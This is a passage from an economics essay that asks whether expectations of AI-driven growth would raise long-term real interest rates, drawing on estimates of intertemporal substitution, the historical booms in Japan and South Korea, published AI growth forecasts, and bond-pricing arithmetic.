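| Hall, US | 0 to 0.2 | 5 or more |
| Yogo, eleven countries | at most 0.5 | 2 or more |
| Havranek, corrected estimates as Best and colleagues summarise them | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
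| Best and colleagues, British mortgages | about 0.1 | about 10 |
| Gruber, US taxes | about 2 | about 0.5 |

Most of these values are well above the coefficients of 0.2 to 1 from the regressions on growth forecasts. Noise in the forecasts could explain part of the gap. The inflation-linked data in levels are consistent with a γ of up to 2.4, which overlaps with Yogo's range and nearly reaches Havranek's. If the assumptions behind that limit hold, the data rule out a γ of 10. The mortgage study covers borrowers with large mortgages, who may be less flexible than the investors who buy thirty-year government bonds.

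Economists have not settled on a value of γ even for routine use. According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomics papers often set the elasticity below 1, while asset-pricing papers typically set it above 1. These choices put γ on opposite sides of the benchmark that Chow and colleagues use.

### Interest rates that should have been 20 percent

A high γ also implies a far higher interest rate in ordinary times than the one observed. Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, built a model that separates people's dislike of risk from their reluctance to shift spending over time. Between 1889 and 1978, US consumption per person grew by about 1.8 percent a year and the real return on safe assets averaged 0.75 percent. With Hall's elasticity of 0.1 and moderate dislike of risk, the model predicts a safe rate of 20 to 25 percent. With impatience of 2 percent and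 a γ of 10, the Ramsey rule gives nearly the same answer, 2 + 10 × 1.8 = 20 percent.

This is a much larger version of the gap that a γ of 1 already leaves, and Weil named it the risk-free rate puzzle. Someone who defends a γ of 10 has to explain what lowers real rates by 19 points in normal times. Making people more patient doesn't solve the problem, because they would have to prefer later consumption to earlier, which Weil dismissed as "a computer's solution".

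A better candidate is the risk that each household faces on its own, such as losing a job. A single family's consumption varies more than average consumption, and families save to protect themselves. Under the formula for precautionary saving, ½γ²Var, with a γ of 10, a standard deviation of about 6 points in a household's yearly consumption growth lowers the safe rate by 19 points, enough to remove the puzzle. *The Equity Premium* (1995), a survey of this literature, concludes that several explanations for the low safe rate are plausible once a model drops the assumption of complete and frictionless markets or the standard form of preferences.

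Explanations of this kind need not weaken the link to growth. Chow and colleagues describe a model by Iván Werning in which households can't insure themselves against their own risks. The real rate there is ρ + γg minus a constant, so rates are lower at every growth rate but rise just as much when growth rises. This holds only if the constant stays fixed, and it depends on household risk. With a γ of 10, an increase in that risk from 6 to 8 points would lower the real rate by another 14 points, so real rates would have fallen sharply whenever jobs became less secure. They haven't, which is a good reason to doubt that γ is as high as 10. With a γ of 2, the gap left to explain is about 5 points, and modest changes in risk move rates by a few tenths of a point.

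This evidence suggests that the regressions on growth forecasts underestimate γ. A γ of 1 or 2 fits the household studies better than 0.5 does, and it doesn't conflict much with the history of interest rates.

### Multiplying an uncertain coefficient by twenty

Chow and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.60 for GDP growth and inflation-linked yields, with a standard error of 0.08. At that coefficient, if expected growth rises by 20 percentage points, the real rate should rise by 12 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points.

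An error of 1.6 points is still small compared with a rise of 12. The choice of data matters much more. The coefficient of 0.65 from inflation-linked bonds predicts a rise of 13 points, while the 0.19 from ordinary bonds predicts 3.8. Neither standard error reflects this gap of about 9 points, because a standard error covers only chance variation within one sample. A rise of 3.8 points is also no bigger than the rise in long-term rates since the Covid recession, so it might not stand out.

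The sceptic's best argument is that a larger change in growth doesn't make the sign of its effect on rates any more certain. A large change may overwhelm the other influences on rates, but it multiplies the error in γ along with γ itself. Suppose a cautious reader of the literature puts γ at 0.3 with a standard error of 0.3. If growth rises by 20 points, the predicted rise in rates is 6 points with a standard error of 6, and the chance that rates would fall is about 16 percent, the same as for a one-point rise in growth.

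There are good reasons to doubt that higher growth raises interest rates at all. Lunsford and West found no positive link between productivity growth and real rates. The household studies estimate high values of γ, which would imply a positive effect, but most of them can't rule out an elasticity of zero or slightly below. γ is very large and positive when the elasticity is just above zero, but very large and negative when it is just below. The theory that an extra unit of consumption is worth less to richer people excludes the negative values, but that theory is what the sceptic wants tested. In a 2026 model by Caleb Maresca, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent.

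However, a sceptic who argues that we don't know γ must accept that it could also be large. With the values of 2 to 3 from the household studies, 20 extra percentage points of growth would add 40 to 60 points to the real rate. Anyone who expects no visible rise must believe that γ is close to zero or negative, and a low correlation is not evidence of that. The regressions on growth forecasts also point to a positive coefficient, though they could share a bias.

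More data of the same kind would do little to settle how large the effect is. Another decade of growth forecasts between 1 and 3 percent would reduce the standard errors, but the gap between the estimates of 0.19 and 0.65 would remain, because they come from samples with different countries and bonds.

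## What happened to real rates where growth was fastest?

East Asia after the Second World War is the nearest thing to a test outside the usual range of growth, because Japan, South Korea and China each grew very fast for decades. With impatience of 1 percent and a γ of 1, the Ramsey rule implies a real rate of 9 percent when growth per person is 8 percent. Bank depositors in all three countries earned far less than that for most of the period, yet national saving rose.

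### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan's output grew by 9 to 10 percent a year between 1955 and 1973, or roughly 8 percent per person. According to Yülek's *On the Financial Repression in Japan During the High Growth Period (1953-73)*, banks paid 4 percent on three-month deposits while consumer prices rose by an average of 4.4 percent a year, so depositors lost a little in real terms. From the late 1950s, firms paid real rates of about 3 percent on bank loans.

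Hayashi (1989), in *Japan's Saving Rate*, recalculated Japan's saving using American accounting rules. Japanese statisticians had overstated saving because they deducted wear and tear on buildings and machines at their original prices, which were too low after inflation. On the corrected figures, national saving peaked at about 26 percent of net national product in 1970. It was far lower between 1955 and 1965, so the very high saving came after fast growth had begun.

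South Korea also grew fast before it saved heavily. Carroll and Weil (1993) report in *Saving and Growth* that the country grew 6.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1974 while saving 10.4 percent of its income. From 1975 to 1987 it grew 5.3 percent a year and saved an average of 27.8 percent. Real interest rates turned positive in the early 1980s as inflation settled, according to *Financial liberalization*, an article in K-Developedia, an online archive on Korean development. Depositors had earned better returns for a few years after 1965, when the government sharply raised bank rates.

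China's output grew by about 10 percent a year from 1980 to 2010. Its gross national saving rose from about a third of output to about half, while one-year bank deposits in the 2000s paid close to zero after inflation.

### Governments set the rates

None of these deposit rates came from a free market. Economists call it financial repression when a government caps interest rates, makes banks hold large reserves and directs credit to favoured borrowers. McKinnon explains in *Financial Liberalization and Economic Development* that such rules combine with inflation to make real deposit rates low or negative.

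Japan capped deposit rates, held back the bond and stock markets, and restricted the movement of money across its borders, so people had few places to put their savings except a bank. These rules can't fully explain their saving, since Yülek notes that Turkey had similar rules from 1965 to 1979 and its people put relatively little into banks. At the official rates, firms wanted to borrow more than banks could lend from their deposits, and the Bank of Japan made up part of the difference. This excess demand means that rates would have been higher in a free market.

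How much higher depends on which rate and which prices we use. Japanese banks often made a borrower leave part of a loan on deposit. A firm that borrowed 100 yen at 7.5 percent and left 25 yen in the bank at 4 percent paid a net 6.5 yen in interest on the 75 yen it could use, or 8.7 percent. Wholesale prices rose by only 1.3 percent a year. The table shows the γ that each combination implies if impatience is 1 percent and people expected growth of 8 percent per person.

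| Japanese rate | Nominal rate | Real rate, consumer prices | Implied γ | Real rate, wholesale prices | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month deposit | 4.0% | −0.4% | −0.18 | 2.7% | 0.21 |
| Bank loan | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.26 | 6.2% | 0.65 |
| Bank loan with a quarter left on deposit | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.41 | 7.4% | 0.80 |

McKinnon and the economist Akiyoshi Horiuchi used wholesale prices to adjust for inflation, found that Japanese real rates were high by international standards, and concluded that Japan had not repressed its financial markets. Yülek prefers consumer prices because they better reflect the choice between consuming and saving. Yülek is right for the Ramsey rule, which is about that choice. But a manufacturer deciding whether to borrow cares about the price of what it sells, and in a country where productivity grows much faster in factories than in services, consumer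 prices rise faster than wholesale prices.

A few Japanese rates did move freely, including the rate on overnight loans between banks and the yield on telephone bonds. Both were generally above bank lending rates. The highest values in the series Yülek plots are around 15 percent, which is a real rate of 10 to 11 percent given average consumer price inflation. That would put γ at about 1.2. A γ of 2, which the household studies of saving can support, would have required a real rate of 17 percent.

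In South Korea, the gap between official and free rates was wider. Firms that could not get bank loans borrowed from informal lenders in the curb market, where rates were roughly 50 percent a year in the late 1960s, while consumer prices were rising by little more than 10 percent. Part of the difference compensated lenders for risk, and in August 1972 the government did impose easier terms on what borrowers owed them. Even so, real rates of 30 or 40 percent are hardly evidence that fast growth has no effect on interest rates.

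### High returns on capital, low returns to savers

If a poor country grows quickly because it is short of machines and buildings, each new machine should earn a high return. King and Rebelo (1989) calculated that return for postwar Japan in *Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model*. Japan's output per person rose from 19 percent of the American level in 1950 to 74 percent in 1980. If rebuilding the capital stock from domestic saving explained all of that catch-up, the interest rate in 1950 should have been nearly 500 percent.

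No one in Japan earned the 500 percent return that the model implied. King and Rebelo traced that figure to the model's assumptions about production, which make capital extremely valuable when it is scarce. Savers' behavior barely affects it. They concluded that most such growth must come from other sources, such as education or better technology. The absence of 500 percent returns is therefore weak evidence against the Ramsey rule, which implies a real rate of only 9 percent in this case.

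Some Japanese investors did earn high returns. Carroll and Weil cite work by Lawrence Christiano showing that Japanese shares in the 1960s and 1970s returned roughly as much as capital does in a standard growth model. They doubt this matters much, because most households did not keep their savings in shares. But the Japanese case does show that owners of capital can do well out of fast growth while people with safe deposits earn almost nothing. A long-term real yield is a safe return, so it may stay low during a boom that clearly raises company profits.

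### Did savers see the growth coming?

The table is based on the assumption that Japanese savers expected the growth they got, but in 1955 they probably didn't. Gourinchas and Jeanne (2009), in *Capital Flows to Developing Countries*, cite earlier research showing that a country's growth in one decade barely predicts its growth in the next. They consider it reasonable to assume that people in a fast-growing country expect growth to return to normal.

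If Japanese savers expected growth of 3 percent instead of 8, the real rate of 3.1 percent on bank loans would imply a γ of 0.7 instead of 0.26, and the highest free-market rates would allow a γ of about 3.

This defence gets weaker as a boom continues. By 1970, Japan had grown rapidly for about fifteen years. Noland notes that South Korea's output fell in only two years, 1980 and 1998, over four decades. People in either country are unlikely to have kept expecting ordinary growth throughout, yet their saving rates rose as the evidence of fast growth accumulated.

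### Faster growth was followed by more saving

Carroll and Weil simulated how saving responds in a standard growth model when technological progress speeds up from 2 to 3 percent a year. With a γ of 1, saving drops at once and stays below its old level for eight years. With a γ of 4, it falls and does not recover.

Using five-year averages for up to 64 countries from 1958 to 1987, Carroll and Weil found that faster growth tended to be followed by higher saving, but higher saving was not followed by faster growth. A few countries account for much of the cross-country pattern. When Carroll and Weil left out Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong, the estimated effect of growth on saving fell from 1.06 to 0.62, with a standard error of 0.69.

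Carroll and Weil also looked at American households, where unforeseen growth is less of a problem because education and occupation help predict how fast a person's income will rise. In a sample of 287 households headed by people in their thirties, those with faster predictable income growth had accumulated more wealth relative to income. The effect shrank once Carroll and Weil allowed for the level of income, but two other surveys gave similar results. Patience could explain part of this, since patient people may both study longer and save more.

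Overland, Carroll and Weil (2000) showed in *Saving and Growth with Habit Formation* that growth can raise saving if people judge their consumption against what they are used to. In *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, however, Dynan (2000) found no sign of such habits in American households' yearly spending on food.

*The Japanese Saving Rate* (Imrohoroglu, Imrohoroglu and Chen, 2006) puts Japan's actual productivity growth into a standard model and gets saving rates reasonably close to the observed ones from 1956 to 2000, so Japan's saving may not need a special explanation. An earlier version, *Japanese Saving Rate*, attributes the pattern mainly to changes in productivity growth and to how little capital Japan had at the start.

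The standard model can produce high saving because it treats Japan as a closed economy. Faster productivity growth makes investment more profitable, so firms compete for funds and the return on saving rises until people are willing to save more. In the model with habits, people can save more even without a higher return, which would push interest rates down. Both models fit a country that grows fast and saves a lot. Telling them apart would require knowing what an extra yen of saving would have earned in a free market, but the Japanese government capped what most savers could earn.

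### Capital did not go to the fastest growers

International lending shows how much countries saved and borrowed even where interest rates are uninformative. If people in a fast-growing country want to spend some of their future income now and its firms want to invest, the country should borrow from abroad.

Gourinchas and Jeanne studied 68 developing countries from 1980 to 2000 and found that those with faster productivity growth tended to receive less foreign capital. South Korea's productivity grew by 4.1 percent a year and it invested 34 percent of its output, but it received almost no net foreign capital. Madagascar's productivity fell by 1.5 percent a year, yet it received foreign capital equal to 7 percent of its output annually. Across the sample, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with a capital inflow smaller by about 0.8 percent of output.

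To find the cause, they calculated what tax or subsidy on saving would make a standard model match each country. Taiwan and Singapore behaved as if their governments were adding about 6 percentage points to the yearly return on saving, while Rwanda and Angola behaved as if theirs were subtracting about 6. They called the pattern "a saving puzzle" because distortions to investment could not explain it.

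Foreign aid accounts for part of the negative relationship between growth and capital inflows, since aid goes to countries that are doing badly. After Gourinchas and Jeanne subtracted aid, the relationship was close to zero and no longer statistically significant. In the published version, *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* (2013), they claim only that capital does not flow *more* to countries that invest and grow more. Even a zero relationship is a problem for the theory, which predicts a strongly positive one.

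The explanations have different implications for γ. Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych attribute the puzzle to transactions between governments, such as official loans and the purchase of foreign reserves. If so, the puzzle is weak evidence about how households respond to expected growth. Benhima (2008) attributes it to risk, with entrepreneurs in fast-growing countries investing heavily in their own businesses and holding foreign bonds in case those investments fail.

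A 2016 Bank of Canada paper, *Capital Flows to Developing Countries: Is There an Allocation Puzzle?*, points to a shortage of consumer credit. People who can't borrow against their future income can't spend it early, and in this model fast-growing countries buy more safe assets. Their growth therefore lowers the world's risk-free interest rate, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts that growth raises it. Consumers in rich countries can borrow much more easily, so this mechanism should be weaker in a boom centred there. Benhima's mechanism carries over better, because founders and investors in a technology boom also have much of their wealth in risky firms. In a worldwide boom they could not all send their savings abroad, so they would have to compete for the same safe bonds, which would hold yields down.

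### The American boom of the 1990s

The United States had a smaller change in growth but a much freer bond market. From the mid-1990s, output per hour grew 3.6 percent a year for about eight years, up from an earlier trend of 1.7 percent (Klein 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Rates*). Real interest rates rose during the boom, but they started well above their August 2026 level.

The size of the rise in real rates is consistent with the regressions on growth forecasts. Ten-year TIPS yielded about 3.5 percent in January 1997 and a little over 4 percent in early 2000. Dividing the 0.8-point increase by the 1.9-point acceleration in hourly output gives a coefficient of about 0.4. If investors expected only part of the acceleration to last, the true coefficient was higher. Government budgets were also much tighter than they are now, which should have held rates down.

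But the result depends heavily on the dates chosen. By 2003, the ten-year yield had fallen to around 2 percent, although productivity was still growing quickly. Share prices had collapsed, the economy had been through a recession, and the Federal Reserve had cut its rate to 1 percent. Comparing 1997 with 2003 would therefore give a negative coefficient.

Klein thinks monetary policy was probably too loose during the boom, so rates should have risen further than they did. In an earlier instalment, Klein attributes the upward pressure on rates to firms' demand for capital, which the Ramsey rule leaves out. The rise in the late 1990s could reflect that demand, growth's effect on savers, or both.

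### A constant coefficient, or a falling one?

To tell whether γ falls as growth rises, we would need a good estimate at 2 percent growth and another at 8 or 10. The regressions give about 0.2 to 1 for ordinary growth. Japan gives a range from slightly below zero to about 1.2 if savers foresaw the boom, and a wider one if they didn't. These ranges are consistent with a constant γ of 0.5 and also with a γ that halves between 2 and 8 percent growth, so the evidence doesn't identify γ at high growth.

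The East Asian record is still useful against the more extreme positions. A γ of 2 or more is hard to reconcile with Japanese rates around 1970, when people had good reason to expect rapid growth. The evidence for a γ of zero is weak, because it comes mainly from low deposit rates, which governments capped while free-market rates in Japan and South Korea were much higher.

Growth of 10 percent is also only a third of the 30 percent in the AI scenarios, so most of the range up to 30 percent remains untested. The historical booms are closer to the AI scenarios in how much richer people became. At 8 percent a year, income per person quadruples in 18 years, roughly the length of Japan's boom, and at 30 percent it takes a little over five. But Japanese families in the 1960s were buying refrigerators and cars that Americans already owned, so they knew what more money would get them, whereas people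 at the start of an AI boom would have no richer country to look at.

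## How far would yields rise if investors were certain of AI-driven growth?

In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) found forecasts of AI's contribution to yearly growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. An investor certain of the highest forecast would demand a much higher yield on a thirty-year bond, even if the growth coefficient, γ, were small. For an investor who expects growth of 4 or 5 percent, the yield could rise by a fraction of a percentage point or by as much as two or three points, depending on γ.

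### Forecasts from 2.5 percent to yearly doublings

The highest forecasts come from people in the AI industry. Moll and Imas (2026) quote three of them in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. In 2026 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, though two doublings in a decade would require only about 15 percent a year. None of the three statements includes a probability.

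Chow and colleagues use Tom Davidson's 2021 threshold of 30 percent as their benchmark. In 2023, Davidson built a model whose median date for transformative AI was 2043.

Most economists expect less. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports several groups' forecasts of US growth, both overall and if AI progress is rapid. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios up to 2030. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) works backwards from technology companies' spending on AI.

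| Forecast | Published | Yearly growth | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | September 2026 | 15% | By 2030 | None given |
| Wachter and Wachter, highest scenario | June 2026 | 8.3 points from AI | 2024–2030 | 25% |
| Wachter and Wachter, middle scenario | June 2026 | 2.8 points from AI | 2024–2030 | 50% |
| Wachter and Wachter, lowest scenario | June 2026 | 0.8 points from AI | 2024–2030 | 25% |
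| Karger and colleagues, AI experts, rapid progress | March 2026 | 5.3% | 2045–2049 | Least likely of three scenarios |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress | March 2026 | 3.5% | 2045–2049 | 14% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, overall | March 2026 | 2.5% | 2045–2049 | Median forecast |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 4 to 5% | Next 10 to 15 years | Above 10% "extremely unlikely" |

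Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a standard textbook model, machines that replace workers remove the limit that labour puts on output, so growth can become explosive. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research group Epoch AI, shows how easily models produce this result. On its default settings, the group's own model has the economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which its developers consider extremely unlikely.

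Moll and Imas argue that for this to happen in a real economy, automation would have to spread quickly to nearly every industry, people would have to keep spending their money on things machines can make, and firms would need buyers for all the extra output. They think AI capabilities are already exploding, and they disagree with the industry forecasters about how fast the economy can absorb AI. They call 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline with enormous uncertainty, not a forecast.

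They have also bet that US output per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a year, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook*. If that is right, the bet shows only that one side puts the chance above 20 percent and the other below.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes a survey of 69 economists and 52 AI experts that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. For AI experts, the range was 2.3 to 9.3 percent.

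Some economists in the survey doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That is a weak argument when the question is whether AI will do something unprecedented. They had a better argument that the effects of AI could be delayed, since electrification and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. An investor who shared the median economist's view could therefore be certain of rapid AI progress and still expect growth of 3.5 percent. A low real yield would not show that this investor doubted rapid AI progress.

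Wachter and Wachter start from the $380 billion that five large technology companies spent on capital equipment in 2025 and forecasts of roughly twice that in 2026. They calculate that this investment pays off only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold, which would add around 5 percent to GDP by 2030. One further jump of the same size would bring the total to about 20 percent, and two would bring it to 58 percent. To represent maximum uncertainty, they give each further jump a 50 percent chance, which produces the probabilities in the table. The investment data do not show how likely the jumps are, and the companies may be spending too much.

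Wachter and Wachter also expect growth of about 7 percent a year in the very long run, but they get this number from share prices. They add a 5 percent risk premium for shares to the thirty-year real yield of 2.7 percent, subtract a dividend yield of about 1 percent, and treat the rest as growth. Using this estimate to judge whether the real yield is too low would be circular, because the real yield is one of its inputs.

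### How a long yield averages growth

If investors are certain about the future, lending for thirty years must pay the same as lending for one year thirty times in a row. Otherwise everyone would choose whichever paid more. For a bond that makes a single payment at the end, the yield y therefore satisfies

(1 + y)³⁰ = (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r₃₀)

where r₁ is the real rate in the first year, r₂ the rate in the second, and so on. When the rates are not too high, y is close to their average. Under the Ramsey rule, each yearly rate is ρ + γg, so

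rise in yield = γ × extra growth × share of the bond's life with extra growth

Suppose growth is 2 percent for fifteen years and 20 percent for the next fifteen. The extra 18 points last for half the life of a 30-year bond, so average growth over the bond's life rises by 9 points. With a γ of 0.5, the yield rises by 4.5 points. The yield would rise by 7.5 points if the fast growth began after five years, and by 1.5 points if it began after twenty-five.

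The yield depends only on total growth over the thirty years to the final payment, so the order of fast and slow years doesn't matter. Moll and Imas recommend forecasting in a similar way, by asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years and then working out the growth rate. If growth is 4.7 percent a year, people will be twice as rich in fifteen years. If it is 16.6 percent, they will be ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty.

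A single year of very fast growth therefore has little effect on a long-term yield. If output per person grew by 15 percent in 2033 and by 2 percent in every other year, Moll and Imas would lose their bet, but average growth over thirty years would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. With a γ of 0.5, that would raise the thirty-year yield by about 0.2 points.

### The rise for each growth rate and coefficient

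The next table shows how many percentage points would be added to a thirty-year bond's yield if growth were 2 percent a year for the first fifteen years and faster for the last fifteen. A late start is a reasonable assumption even for optimists. Elon Musk, who in May 2026 expected the economy to double in five or six years, guessed in September that US growth would be about 4 percent in 2027 (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%*, 2026).

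| Growth coefficient (γ) | 4.5% growth | 10% growth | 20% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 18.0 | 28.0 |

The formula is an approximation, but exact compounding changes the results by no more than about an eighth, even in the last column. After fifteen years of 4.5 percent growth, people are nearly twice as rich as when the faster growth began. At 10 percent they are about four times as rich, at 20 percent fifteen times, and at 30 percent fifty-one times.

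The same formula gives the smallest coefficient that would produce a rise of a given size.

| Rise in the thirty-year yield | 4.5% growth | 10% growth | 20% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 3 points | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

A rise of one percentage point would be easy to measure but hard to attribute to AI. The US thirty-year real yield rose by two points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and monetary policy. A three-point rise would be much harder to explain without AI.

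The regressions on growth forecasts gave coefficients (γ) of about 0.2 to 1. Growth of 20 percent would raise yields by at least one point anywhere in that range, and by at least three points in all but the lowest part of it. Growth of 4.5 percent would raise them by one point only if γ were near the top of the range, and a three-point rise would require a γ of 2.4, higher than any of those regressions found. If output doubled every year for fifteen years, a γ of 0.03 would be enough to add a point, but people would be more than 30,000 times as rich, and nobody knows what an extra unit of consumption would be worth to them.

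### Bonds that pay interest along the way

US inflation-linked bonds pay interest every six months, so lenders get some of their money back before a late boom begins, which makes the bonds' yields less sensitive to the boom. Suppose real rates are 3 percent for fifteen years and 12 percent for the next fifteen, which corresponds to 20 percent growth with a γ of 0.5. The yield on a 30-year bond with a single final payment would rise by about 4.5 points. A new 30-year bond that pays interest annually and sells at face value would yield only 5.4 percent, a rise of 2.4 points.

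For such a bond, the smallest coefficient that adds one point is higher than in the table, about 0.16 for growth of 20 percent and 1.2 for growth of 4.5 percent. If real rates stay at 3 percent for the first fifteen years, no later boom can push the yield above about 8.4 percent, because at that yield the interest from those fifteen years is worth as much as the original loan.

A headline yield of 5 or 6 percent could therefore reflect a much larger expected boom than it seems to. Analysts can avoid this problem by using bond prices to calculate what a single payment in thirty years is worth today. Chow and colleagues took their American yields from a curve that the Federal Reserve fits to bond prices.

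### Most forecasts end before the bond matures

A thirty-year bond sold at the end of 2026 matures at the end of 2056. Korinek and colleagues' model stops in 2030, mainly because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham, covers 2025 to 2035. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next ten or fifteen years and say they won't argue about 2080 or 2100. An investor who believes any of these forecasts still has to make assumptions about growth for most of the bond's life.

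The assumption about growth after 2030 can matter more than the forecast for 2030. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If growth then returned to normal, the extra output would add only 0.9 points a year to average growth over thirty years. With a γ of 0.5, the yield would rise by about half a point. If growth instead stayed at 15 percent until the bond matured, the yield would rise by around 6 points.

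Wachter and Wachter extend their scenarios to 2050. In the highest, which they call "singularity", AI has by then raised GDP by an expected 231 percent, or about 4.7 extra points of growth a year since 2024. In the lowest, it has raised GDP by an expected 30 percent, or 1 point a year. If investors were certain of these paths, then with a γ of 0.5, a long yield would rise by about 2.3 points in the highest scenario and half a point in the lowest. Even the larger rise is smaller than the one produced by 20 percent growth in the second half of the bond's life.

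Forecasts of rapid growth later in the century need not affect the bond's yield. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly even if AI can broadly replace human labour. An investor who was certain of explosive growth but expected it to start in 2070 would have no reason to demand a higher yield on a bond that matures in 2056.

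These calculations all assume that people consume the extra output as it arrives, but investment would delay some of that consumption. In Wachter and Wachter's highest scenario, AI investment eventually settles at about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of the output AI has added, leaving most of the extra output for consumption. Investment takes a larger share of that output during the build-up.

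### Where the size of the coefficient matters

If investors were certain of 20 or 30 percent growth for half the life of the bond, its yield would rise noticeably however the dispute over historical estimates is resolved. A γ of 0.2 would add 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points to the yield, and a γ of 1 would add 9 to 14.

With growth of 10 percent, the low end of what Amodei suggested, the same two coefficients imply that yields would rise by 0.8 or 4 percentage points. The lower figure could easily go unnoticed, while the higher one would exceed the thirty-year real yield of 2.7 percent that Wachter and Wachter report.

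The historical estimates matter a great deal for Moll and Imas's baseline. Growth of 4.5 percent would add a quarter of a point to long-term yields if γ is 0.2 and 1.25 points if it is 1. Only a γ of about 2, which some of the household studies support, would add as much as 2.5 points. Growth of 4.5 percent would be more than twice today's rate, yet investors could be certain of it without causing a clear rise in long-term yields. If they thought fast growth was only probable, yields would rise even less.

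## Why does uncertainty about AI put a ceiling on the rise in yields?

With a γ of 1, a thirty-year bond's yield would rise by about 14 percentage points if investors were certain of 30 percent growth in the second half of its life. The rise would be 7.3 points if they gave that growth a 90 percent chance, and 0.73 points if they gave it a 20 percent chance. At 20 percent, no growth rate could raise the yield by more than 0.74 points.

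Suppose a bond makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $100 in thirty years. At a real yield of 3 percent, it costs about $41 today. Investors then decide there is a one in five chance that AI will make everyone enormously rich before the bond matures. People that rich would hardly care about another $100, so in that future the bond is at worst worth nothing. In all other futures, it is worth what it was before. The price can therefore fall by at most a fifth, to about $33, which would raise the yield to 3.7 percent.

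### From the price to the ceiling

The price of a safe bond is the average discount factor over all futures. Suppose there are only two. In the ordinary future, which has probability 1 − p, the discount factor for a payment in T years is M. In the fast-growth future, which has probability p, total consumption growth up to year T is higher by G, measured in logarithms. With a growth coefficient of γ, the discount factor there is M × e^(−γG). The price is

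P = (1 − p)M + pMe^(−γG) = M × [1 − p(1 − e^(−γG))]

With continuous compounding, the yield is −ln(P)/T. Without any chance of fast growth, the price would be M, so the possibility of fast growth raises the yield by

−ln[1 − p(1 − e^(−γG))] / T

As growth gets faster, e^(−γG) shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, because an extra unit of consumption is never worth less than nothing. The rise in the yield therefore cannot exceed

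−ln(1 − p) / T

This last expression contains neither γ nor the growth rate. The same formula applies to a bond whose issuer might default and repay nothing. A lender wants about one extra percentage point of interest to accept a 1 percent chance each year of losing the whole loan, and about the same for a 1 percent chance each year of becoming so rich that repayment no longer matters.

### A one in five chance of 30 percent growth

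The table uses a thirty-year bond and a 20 percent chance that growth is 28 points faster than usual in the last fifteen years, so G is 0.28 × 15 = 4.2. The figures are calculated from the formula and are not published estimates. The last column shows the result of a tempting shortcut, multiplying γ by the average extra growth investors expect, which is 0.2 × 28 × ½ = 2.8 points.

| γ | Value the bond keeps if growth is fast | Rise in yield (points) | γ × average extra growth (points) |
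|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 43% | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.74 | 5.6 |

The shortcut is tolerable when γ is 0.2 but off by a factor of more than seven when γ is 2. Once fast growth has eliminated most of the bond's value, a higher γ can reduce it little further, so raising γ from 0.5 to 2 adds only 0.1 percentage points to the yield. Economists' disagreement about whether γ is 0.5 or 2 therefore matters little in this example, although it made a difference of 21 points when investors were certain of 30 percent growth.

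For the same reason, the growth rate matters little. With a γ of 1, a 20 percent chance of 10 percent growth raises the yield by 0.50 points, and the same chance of 20 percent growth raises it by 0.69 points. Even if output doubled every year, the rise would be only 0.74 points.

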